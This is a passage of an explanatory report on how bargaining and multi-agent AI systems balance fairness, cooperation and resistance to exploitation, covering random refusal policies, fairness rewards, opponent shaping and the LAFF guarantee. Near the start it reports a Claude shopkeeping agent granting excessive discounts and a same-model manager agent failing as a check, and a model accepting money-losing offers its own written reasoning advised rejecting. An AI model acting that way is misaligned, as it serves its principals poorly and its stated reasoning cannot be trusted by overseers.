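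Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This willingness resembles a prosocial term more than a fairness term, because customers could get a discount without looking worse off than the shop. Kindness doesn't explain all of Claude's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind.

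In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 ran the shop with better tools and a second AI agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, which may be why the manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

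Anthropic had more success with prompts that made Claude research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also started to tire of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts overstates how much harder the agent was to exploit. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not dealt with the agent before, still found ways to get things for free. Anthropic says the models approached business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

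### How soon these results may date

The rankings of particular models will probably go out of date first. Ríos and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini in late 2025, when both were current, and several newer generations have appeared since.

Simple blunders are also becoming less common. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the flagships. But newer models can still make this mistake in other settings. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 offers that would have lost it money, although it had access to its own value or cost. In 11 of these cases, it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation.

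The models' difficulty in profiting from what they know about a partner may also be temporary. Liu and colleagues reduced it without retraining, and developers can also train models specifically to bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this and includes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. A fair agent that does well against current partners could therefore do much worse within a year.

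More skilled partners would make less difference to an agent that cooperates unconditionally, because exploiting it takes little skill. A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one gets a payoff of −1.8, and the other four don't need to know anything about that diner to produce this result.

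## Refusing unfair offers so that they do not pay

A strategic partner can easily exploit a bargaining agent that accepts every offer. An agent that refuses everything below half deters such a partner, but loses the whole deal whenever an honest partner has a slightly different idea of half. An agent can avoid both problems by refusing unfair offers only some of the time, just often enough that a partner does no better with an unfair offer than with a fair one.

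### How often to refuse

The idea goes back to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013). He suggested accepting an unfair deal only if the partner also ends up with less than its fair payoff. In his example, two players can get 12 points each by cooperating or 8 each by fighting, but the partner wants a deal that gives it 13 and the agent 11. Yudkowsky would refuse that deal but accept one that gives the partner 11 and the agent 10, because the partner would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

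One commenter proposed using chance instead of a worse deal. If the agent accepts the 13–11 deal with a probability of 80 percent, and the two fight otherwise, the partner expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. In general, the agent should accept with a probability just under

(F − N) / (D − N)

where F is the partner's fair payoff, D is what it demands and N is what it gets if there is no deal.

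Yudkowsky's later reference page, *Ultimatum Game* (2016), applies this to the ultimatum game. With 10 dollars at stake and an even split as the fair outcome, N is 0 and F is 5. The agent therefore accepts a demand for 6 dollars with a probability just under 5/6 (say, 83 percent) and a demand for 8 dollars with a probability just under 5/8 (say, 62 percent). The table shows the average payoffs, with the partner's first.

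| The agent's policy | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 | Partner demands 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 8 and 2 |
| Refuse less than 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Refuse at random | 5 and 5 | 4.98 and 3.32 | 4.96 and 1.24 |

A strategic partner demands nearly everything from an agent that accepts every offer, but only 5 from an agent that always refuses offers below 5 or one that refuses them at random. Random refusal therefore doesn't bring better offers than a fixed threshold of 5, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out. It helps only when a partner demands more than 5 anyway. Both policies protect the agent better than an envy term does, because no value of α raises the acceptance threshold to half.

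However, this deterrent is very weak. A partner who demands $8 instead of $5 gives up 4 cents on average, while the agent loses $3.76. If the partner thinks that even 2 percent of agents accept everything, demanding $8 becomes the better choice. Yudkowsky calls such agents "doves" and suggests refusing more often where they are common. A small increase can be enough. If a tenth of all agents are doves, the others can deter a demand of $8 by accepting it less than 58 percent of the time instead of 62 percent.

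People refuse much more often than this. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted $4 out of $10 in 79 percent of cases, $3 in 45 percent and $2 in 27 percent, so a proposer who demanded $8 averaged only $2.16. Refusing this often deters greed more reliably, but it also destroys most of the value when the proposer has made an honest mistake.

### When both sides think they are being fair

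Suppose the partner did more of the work and sincerely believes it deserves $6 of the $10. An agent with a fixed threshold of $5 would never make a deal with it. An agent that refuses at random makes the deal 83 percent of the time, and still gives the partner no reason to exaggerate its contribution. The smaller the disagreement, the less often the agent needs to refuse. If the partner insists on $5.01, the agent can accept more than 99 percent of the time, whereas the fixed threshold would leave both with nothing because of a one-cent difference.

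The partner can follow the same policy. If the agent proposes an even split and the partner thinks the agent deserves only 4, the partner accepts just under 80 percent of the time, so each side gets just under 4 on average. A proposer can also protect itself against a responder that accepts nothing less than 9. Yudkowsky would offer 9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that the responder averages less than 5.

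These refusals waste 17 percent of the stakes when the partner demands 6 and 38 percent when it demands 8. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, suggested a less wasteful method in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example, the partner would get 5 dollars, the agent 4, and only 1 would be wasted. Other commenters objected that the partner's payoff would then depend entirely on the agent's opinion. The partner could declare that the agent deserves 1 dollar instead of 4 without losing anything, and use that power for blackmail. Under random refusal, a partner that claims more for itself always loses a little.

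Some waste is probably unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

Agents that learn different standards of fairness do run into this problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a repeated game in which two players must make the same choice to earn anything. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, while if both choose S, they get 2 each. A player who wants the highest total prefers B, and one who cares about equality prefers S. Both standards are impartial, but if the players stick to different ones, neither earns anything.

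Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In ordinary social dilemmas, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with strangers who had learned the same standard, and much worse with those who had learned a different one. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished the partner.

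The proposed remedy was an agent with a list of acceptable standards. When it noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from the list, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. Cooperation then failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. If the first player accepts either standard and the second accepts only equality, they choose S, and the first player gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues conclude that there is a basic tradeoff between cooperating reliably and resisting exploitation. Refusing at random doesn't remove this tradeoff. The first player could accept S in just under half of the rounds, so that the second would gain nothing by insisting on S instead of agreeing to B. But against a second player who never gives way, the first would then average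 about 1, half of what the flexible agent gets.

### False totals and second attempts

The agent also needs to know what the partner gains from the deal to make this calculation. Suppose they are splitting $10, but the partner says the total is $8 and offers $4. The agent sees an even split and is certain to accept, so the partner keeps $6. If the partner had told the truth and demanded the same $6, it would have averaged $4.98.

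An agent that knows the possible totals can do somewhat better. If the total is always either $8 or $10 and the agent can't tell which, it can always accept an offer of $5 but accept an offer of $4 only 83 percent of the time. A partner with $10 then gains nothing by pretending to have $8. But a partner that really has $8 loses 17 percent of its deals, and the agent averages $3.32 from it instead of $4. The agent earns more overall this way only if more than about 40 percent of its partners have $10.

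*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a similar problem, in which one player claims resources and the other sees only a noisy signal of the amount before accepting or contesting the claim. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and noisier signals make it more likely. When the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the signal, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. This is a reason for a bargaining agent to base its refusals on records that both sides can check, such as market prices, rather than on private suspicion.

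A hidden alternative has much the same effect as a false total. In the bicycle sale, the owner would accept 100 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 200. Suppose the agent considers 150 fair and accepts an offer of 120 with a probability of 62 percent. If the buyer can get an equivalent bicycle elsewhere for 170, the buyer still gains 30 when the agent refuses. Offering 120 therefore gains the buyer 61 on average, compared with 50 from paying 150. If the agent still considered 150 fair, it would have to accept 120 less than 40 percent of the time to make the low offer worse for the buyer than paying 150.

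The partner may also ask again. If the agent draws a new random number each time, a partner who demands $8 of the $10, and repeats the demand once if refused, gets a deal 86 percent of the time and averages $6.84. The agent can prevent this by sticking to its first answer. But it can't stop the partner from making the same demand of other agents with the same policy, and a partner with enough agents to try will eventually get its $8. Similarly, Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that a worse deal doesn't deter a partner who can get the same offer again elsewhere.

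### Who commits first

Like any commitment, random refusal deters a partner only if the partner believes the agent will carry it out, and a few past deals aren't enough to show this. A partner would have to watch the agent respond to the same demand about 150 times to distinguish reliably between an acceptance rate of 62 percent, which makes a demand of 8 unprofitable, and one of 70 percent, which makes it profitable. Publishing the probabilities is quicker, but the partner also has to trust that the agent follows them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who ran a risk analytics team, told his boss that he would stay in his job with a probability of 100 percent after the top performance rating, 90 percent after an average one and 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private, and stayed. He had offered a way to verify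 the roll, which his boss didn't think necessary, but a company negotiating with a stranger's software would probably want that verification.

Even if a partner believes the agent's commitment to refuse unfair offers, it may already have committed to making one. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that refusing demands more often the more unfair they are solves the problem only if nearly everyone does the same, or if partners choose their own policies in response to the agent's. The agent doesn't adjust its policy to its partner's, because that would make it exploitable. Its partner can reason in the same way and commit to demanding $8 whatever the agent does. The partner then averages $4.96 and the agent $1.24, less than the $2 that a selfish agent would have accepted.

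The argument has continued in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. One commenter argued that smart agents would solve the problem by refusing unfair offers at random, since nobody gains by committing to an unfair demand against an agent that does this. The agenda's author replied that a partner might commit before learning the agent's policy, hoping the agent would give in. This objection is strongest when two unfamiliar systems meet for the first time. It is weaker for a shopping agent that has followed the same published policy for months, because its partners have had plenty of time to learn the policy.

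A partner who knows the policy may also refuse on principle to respond to it. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game* (2026), another LessWrong post, notes that people on the forum recommend both rejecting unfair offers and never giving in to threats. But rejecting 2 dollars hurts the responder too, and makes sense only as a way to influence the proposer, which is how the post defines a threat. Some replies use fairness to tell the two apart, so that insisting on 5 dollars is legitimate and insisting on 9 is a threat. That works only if both sides already agree on what is fair. Another commenter points out that the payoffs alone don't determine what is fair, because a player splitting apples can claim that each apple is worth twice as much to it, or that it deserves more because it is hungrier.

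For this reason, some researchers look for ways to limit the damage without first agreeing on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) considers programs that can read each other and renegotiate. Suppose two programs each demand 6 of the 10 dollars. Normally both would get nothing. If both can renegotiate, they keep their demands but look for an outcome that is better for both than conflict, and adopt it if their proposals match. In the version the agenda describes, each program gets at least the 4 dollars it would have received by accepting the other's demand.

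However, if conflict does less damage, both sides may demand more. The agenda therefore expects agents to renegotiate only if this doesn't raise their partner's demands. Unlike random refusal, renegotiation also doesn't make an unfair demand unprofitable. It is better suited to preventing disastrous conflicts than to getting a good price on an everyday item such as a bicycle.

### Commitment in the laboratory

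People who can commit in advance might use that power to demand far more than half. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Helsinki Graduate School of Economics, reports a test of this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. The students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner, and in each round a pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

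In the ordinary ultimatum game, proposers didn't know the smallest amount the responder would accept. In another version, the responder announced a minimum before the proposer made an offer, and the software enforced it. A selfish proposer would accept any deal that left it the 2 euros it could get anyway, so a selfish responder should have demanded 10. None did, and the most common demand was 6 euros, an even split. The paper reports an average of about 6.4, but its statistical model treats a demand of 6 as anything from 6 to just under 7, so the true average was probably closer to 6.

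In a third version, both players could commit at the same time. A selfish proposer has no reason to commit, because it can wait and offer exactly what the responder demands. Proposers committed anyway, and by the last rounds almost everyone in both roles had settled on 5 or 6 euros.

When responders could commit, they earned an average of €1.24 more per round than in the ordinary game. Experienced proposers earned about the same either way, so most of the responders' gain came from avoiding failed deals. In the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could.

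Fear of refusal could explain some of this restraint. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a proposer with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would accept a commitment of 7 but would rather take its 2 euros than accept one of 8. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't fully explain the restraint, because proposers in the ordinary game had almost the same opportunity as responders who could commit, and used it much more aggressively. They think people also reciprocate when a partner leaves them good options, and care about having equal opportunities.

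The experiment supports the idea that a visible commitment protects whoever makes it, at least when it can't be withdrawn. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when backing down would cost the responder too much to be worthwhile.

None of the students had to refuse at random, and fixed thresholds worked well because nearly everyone came to see half of the 12 euros as fair. But splitting only the 10 euros left after the proposer's guaranteed 2 would also have been reasonable, giving the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer who insisted on that split would never reach a deal with a responder who held out for 6, and the responder would get nothing. If the responder instead accepted the 5 euros just under 80 percent of the time, the responder would average almost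 4 euros, and the proposer would still gain nothing by insisting on 7 rather than offering 6.

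## Changing the reward and the training partners

Random refusal works with whatever reward an agent learned from. A designer can also change that reward, or the partners the agent trains with.

### Comparing payoffs on each player's own scale

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a Fehr–Schmidt fairness term defects against a partner it knows will defect, whatever its α and β. The agent can lose this protection when the players start from unequal positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one prisoner has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Suppose the partner has the conviction. The table gives the years each player serves, with the agent's sentence first.

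| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Agent defects | 0 and 8 | 2 and 7 |

The partner always serves longer, so only the guilt term applies to the agent. If a year in prison counts as −1 and the partner defects, an agent with β = 0.6 scores −3 − 0.6 × 2 = −4.2 by cooperating and −2 − 0.6 × 5 = −5 by defecting. It therefore cooperates even when it knows the partner will defect, as does any agent with β above 1/3. The partner serves 5 years instead of the 7 it would serve against a selfish agent, and the agent serves 3 instead of 2. The partner benefits without hiding anything, because the agent treats the five-year gap that would result if both defected as an unfair advantage for itself.

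Demir and colleagues focus mainly on the poorer player's incentives. An envy term gives that player a reason to defect, because defecting narrows the gap whatever the other player does. They propose rescaling each player's payoffs before comparing them, so that the player's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. An agent that cooperates with a defector then gets 0 while the partner gets 1, so the agent is behind and does better by defecting. Rescaling also shrinks the gaps to at most 1. In this example, the agent cooperates with a cooperator only if β is above 1, so a designer who rescales payoffs may also have to raise the weights.

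In longer games, nobody knows the best and worst outcomes in advance, so the program uses the highest and lowest running totals that each player has had so far. Demir and colleagues also let agents with more influence over the game have a stronger fairness term. Agents no longer see everyone's payoffs. Each one gets current figures from the agents it can see, and those neighbours pass on older figures about the rest.

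They tested the changes together in Coins and Harvest. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. With the ordinary fairness term, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the remaining apples. With another published fairness reward, the low earners seemed to aim their beams at the high earners, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The revised rewards largely removed both problems. In Coins, agents trained with the revised rewards also began leaving each other's coins alone sooner.

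These tests don't show whether the revised agents resist exploitation, because all the agents in a run used the same method and none was selfish. Rescaling stops a partner from benefiting because its payoffs are naturally low, but it may make another exploit easier. Suppose the agent and its partner both started from 0 and now have running totals of 10. This is the agent's highest total so far, but the partner's once reached 40, so the agent is at 1 on its own scale and the partner is at 0.25. The guilt term then penalises the agent for being far ahead, although the two totals are equal. A partner could produce this gap by eating heavily early on and then waiting for its total to fade.

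A partner could also misreport its position, since agents accept the figures they receive. But the scale limits the damage from one report, because no lie can make the gap larger than 1.

### Combining altruism and fairness

A fairness term may not give an agent enough reason to work for others, while a prosocial term may leave it doing all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula. For two players, it is

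U = (w × own payoff^ρ + (1 − w) × partner's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ make unequal payoffs count for less, so an agent can't make up for one player's low payoff by raising the other's. Each player's payoff is the total reward it collects from the current step onwards, with later rewards discounted. Earlier earnings don't count, so a partner can't look poor by waiting for them to lose weight in the formula, but it also never has to compensate for a lead it has already built.

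Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They used w = 0.3, which gives the partner's payoff more than twice the weight of the agent's own. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten with the ordinary fairness term. Pairs with the combined reward also scored about twice as many points. In the normal version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in six trials, compared with three with the ordinary term.

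Again, both agents in each pair had the same reward, and neither met a selfish partner. The usual prisoner's dilemma suggests what might happen if one did. With w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the values Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, the agent scores 0.84 by cooperating with a known defector and 1 by defecting, so it defects. It still cooperates with a cooperator, because cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores about 0.01.

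In Harvest, Wei and colleagues set ρ to 0.6. At that value, cooperating with a known defector scores 2.76, so the agent cooperates with everyone and a strategic partner can defect every time. The agent starts cooperating with known defectors at a ρ of about 0.22, just above the setting for Cleanup. A designer who tunes ρ for the highest group payoff could easily exceed this threshold without noticing, because agents that all share the same reward never meet such a defector.

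Wei and colleagues also consider it a limitation that their agents tend not to punish free riders. An agent that doesn't punish can still protect itself by withdrawing its help, but in Cleanup that would stop the apples growing for everyone.

### Rewarding partners for what they do

Neither of these rewards accounts for how a partner got its payoff. Designers have also built agents that respond to a partner's conduct, in line with the theory of reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), who showed how badly unconditional cooperators fared in Coins, also proposed an early remedy. Their agent learns a cooperative strategy and a selfish one. It normally cooperates, but tracks how much the partner gains by defecting. When that gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly long enough to cancel it, then cooperates again.

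In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator. Each round of mutual defection then gives it 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, so one such round cancels the gain and two make defecting unprofitable. Selfish learners trained in Coins against an agent that punishes defection this way learned to cooperate. But the agent has to estimate the partner's gains correctly, which is harder if the partner can hide its payoffs.

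An agent can avoid that problem by looking only at what the partner does for the agent itself. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, developed a method called LASE, in which an agent gives part of its reward to partners who help it. With two players, the share it gives is

(value of the partner's actual move − value expected from the partner) / (value of its best move − value of its worst move)

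Here "value" means the future reward the agent expects for itself. The agent predicts the partner's moves by imagining the game from the partner's position. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. With more players, the program divides each share by the number of partners, so the agent never gives away more than it has. The formula doesn't include the partner's payoff, so a partner gains nothing by hiding it.

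Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted players. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The agent gave more of its reward to the cleaner than to the apple-eater. When they replaced the scripted players with three selfish learners, one learned to clean in return for gifts, while the LASE agent and the other two learners ate apples. In the same position, an agent trained to maximize the group's reward did all the cleaning itself and got no apples.

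The LASE agent did better than it would have in a group of four selfish learners, who earn almost nothing. Conditional gifts protected it from doing all the work, but it was the only one rewarding the cleaner, and the other two selfish learners benefited from the apples without giving anything.

The formula also has a weakness that the tests with these partners didn't cover. It rewards a partner for doing better than expected, so a completely reliable helper eventually receives nothing. Suppose a partner helps with probability p and otherwise doesn't help, and the agent predicts this probability correctly. Each time the partner helps, it receives a share of 1 − p, so its average share is p(1 − p). This is highest when it helps only half the time. A partner that cares mainly about gifts therefore has a reason to be unreliable.

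Kong and colleagues tried a simpler version that treats all of a partner's moves as equally likely. In the two-move example, a reliable helper would then receive half the agent's reward every time, so a partner would no longer gain by being unreliable. Agents using this version performed only slightly worse in their games, but they gave away more. In Cleanup, gifts rose from 35 to 46 percent of the agent's reward. Kong and colleagues did not test either version against a partner trained to win gifts by appearing helpful before turning selfish.

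### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can use similar rewards to fine-tune language models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but may have made them easier for self-interested agents to exploit. The risk depends on which moral rule the reward encodes. A utilitarian reward that adds up both players' payoffs would make the agent cooperate even with known defectors. A reward could instead penalise the agent only for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

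If that penalty is large enough and the agent otherwise plays selfishly, the agent copies the partner's last move. The partner then can't profit from the agent's moral rule, at least until the last round.

However, training on this kind of game may not teach the wider habits that a developer wants. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35 percent, but only when the training games were repeated public goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity. Two-player games still make it easiest to learn to respond to a particular partner's conduct, because withholding a contribution from a public good hurts cooperators too. A developer who wants both good general behaviour and resistance to exploitation may therefore need both types of game, and should test for each goal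 separately.

### Training with partners in mind

All of these agents need a designer to decide in advance what counts as fair or cooperative. An agent can also learn to reciprocate from its own payoff alone. Opponent shaping gives the agent credit for changing how its partner will behave, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do because it treats the partner as part of the environment.

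Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, to language models. As usual, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected for itself. The method also accounts for whether an action turned out better or worse than expected for the partner. It makes actions that help the partner more likely if the game has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the partner more likely if it has gone badly.

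The trained models cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors across the paper's games. They also resisted exploitation by new partners that Piche and colleagues trained to exploit them. This is stronger evidence than a match against a standard selfish agent, because the exploiters could look for weaknesses in the particular model they faced and could have learned to feign cooperation if that increased their reward. But one training run may not find every weakness, and Savcı's simple script sometimes did better than the trained exploiters.

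Advantage Alignment has no fairness term, so it protects the agent's own payoff without making the agent value equality. If a partner is content with a poor deal, nothing in the method makes the agent offer a better one. A designer could add a fairness term and train the agent the same way, but the term might bring back some of the weaknesses. Training exploiters against agents with and without the term would show whether it does.

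### What a guarantee can promise

Tests against trained exploiters can't rule out a better exploiter. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, instead proved that one kind of exploitation doesn't benefit the exploiter when used against their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly). They illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken. If both players give way, they get 0.5 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If only one gives way, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. A bully who never gives way will get 1 from any learner that finds its best response, because the learner gets 0.25 by giving way and nothing otherwise.

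Their standard of fairness starts from the payoff each player can guarantee without the other's cooperation, which is 0.25 in this game. The fair outcome maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over that payoff. In that outcome, the players take turns giving way and average 0.625 each.

The agent must be able to punish a partner for departing from the fair outcome. Suppose the partner gets F per round from the fair outcome, S per round while the agent is punishing it, and a one-time gain of r from departing. A punishment of K rounds is enough if

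K × (F − S) > r

In the prisoner's dilemma, F is 3, S is 1 and r is 2, so K must be at least 2.

LAFF first tries to learn the best response to its partner. If its average payoff stays below a fairness threshold V, it switches to enforcing the fair outcome. DiGiovanni and Tewari's guarantee applies to a partner that follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds. Even the best response to this rule must give the agent less than V minus a small tolerance, and the partner must get more than its fair payoff if the agent plays safe. They call an algorithm non-exploitable if such a partner can't keep its average payoff above its fair payoff by any fixed margin over a long game. LAFF is non-exploitable with high probability whenever the agent can enforce the fair outcome.

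They also tested LAFF in 11 games that each lasted 200,000 rounds. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1. The ranges in the table cover both player positions. Q-learning is a standard method for learning a best response.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Bully against Q-learning | 0.85–0.91 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Bully against LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49–0.55 |
| LAFF against LAFF | 0.74–0.77 | 0.74–0.77 |

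Someone who knows the other side uses LAFF would therefore do better to use LAFF too than to bully. But if the partner is already committed to bullying, LAFF earns about 0.13 less than an agent that gives in. Random refusal has the same problem with a partner who commits first.

LAFF isn't a fair agent either. It first pushes for the deal that is best for itself, and tries to enforce the fair outcome only if the partner doesn't accept. Against Q-learning, it earned 0.84 to 0.90 while its partner earned 0.66 to 0.71. A designer who wants fair outcomes would have to remove the first step. That probably wouldn't weaken LAFF's protection against bullies much, because it resists them by enforcing the fair outcome.

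The guarantee doesn't cover several of the routes to exploitation described earlier. DiGiovanni and Tewari assume that both players know all the payoffs, so the guarantee doesn't apply when a partner conceals its payoffs. It also doesn't cover a partner that cooperates for 199,999 rounds and then defects, because that partner isn't following a fixed rule based on recent rounds. Finally, the guarantee requires a long game. LAFF sometimes fell well short of its targets even after 200,000 rounds, and few bargaining agents will meet the same partner that often.

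*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that in some repeated games, every learning algorithm will earn less against some adaptive partner than the best strategy on a fixed list would have earned. Any useful guarantee therefore has to limit the partners or games it covers, or use a weaker standard of success.

Researchers are still working on how to measure success against partners that adapt. The usual measure, external regret, compares what an agent earned with what another choice would have earned against the same moves by the partner. Suppose an agent always defects against a partner that copies its last move. Once the partner starts defecting too, the agent gets 1 point a round. Cooperating against those same moves would have earned 0, so external regret shows no mistake. But the partner would have returned the cooperation, and the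 agent could have earned 3 points a round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes such reactions into account.

### Paying partners to cooperate

Some designers let agents pay each other for cooperation. In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) tested a method in which each agent learns how its payments will change the other's behaviour. The payments come out of the payer's own reward. Chelărescu counted an agent as exploited if it earned less, including payments received, than selfish learners earn without payments.

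The simplest test used a two-player version of Escape Room. One player has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can collect 1.1 points at the door. Selfish learners stayed where they were and got 0. When the agents could give each other points, one learned to pull the lever, and the other then stopped giving it points. The first agent kept pulling the lever at a loss, out of a habit it had learned while receiving points.

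Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, so that they wouldn't learn habits from those payments. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to 0. The game may have made the method look worse than it is. Cooperation created only 0.1 points of value, so both sides could gain only if the payment was between 1 and 1.1. If cooperation created more value, agents would have a better chance of finding a payment that suits both.

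In Cleanup, the agent collecting apples paid the cleaner and lost out, ending with −60 points to the cleaner's 100, whereas selfish learners got 5 each. The pair produced 40 points instead of 10, so each could have had 20 if the payer had paid 80 points less. But when the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Rejecting payments can't help an agent that pays too much. LASE agents can't go into debt this way, because they give away only a share of what they earn.

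A binding contract could stop a payer from withdrawing payment after the work is done. Demir and colleagues mention a system in which agents agree to exchange rewards based on their actions, but they note that such methods often need a central judge to decide which actions are cooperative. A partner would then have an incentive to mislead the judge.

### Which defences researchers have tested

The table compares how these defences and Savcı's retraining fare against four ways to exploit the agent. Concealment means hiding or misstating payoffs. Shirking means secretly idling until the agent has done its share. Free-riding means openly taking without contributing, and includes bullying. Feigned cooperation means cooperating until the agent trusts the partner or has formed habits, then stopping.

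"Partly" means that partners could use the route, but the experiment didn't isolate it. In Trust-and-Split, for example, greedy partners could misstate what the coins were worth to them. Nobody has tested any of these defences against shirking in this sense, perhaps because most of the games score coins and apples and subtract nothing for effort.

| Defence | Concealment | Shirking | Free-riding | Feigned cooperation |
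|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled comparison (Demir and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Altruism with fairness (Wei and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Temporary punishment (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Untested | Untested | Tested; selfish learners cooperated | Untested |
| Gifts for helpful moves (Kong and colleagues) | Untested, but the formula ignores partners' payoffs | Untested | Tested; defectors got less, but some free-riding remained | Untested |
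| Advantage Alignment (Piche and colleagues) | Partly | Untested | Tested; held up against trained exploiters | Partly |
| LAFF (DiGiovanni and Tewari) | Excluded by assumption | Untested | Tested and proved for fixed bullies | Not covered by the guarantee |
| Retraining against exploiters (Savcı) | Untested | Untested | Tested; reduced, not eliminated | Untested |
| Rejecting payments (Chelărescu) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested; ended both exploitation and cooperation |
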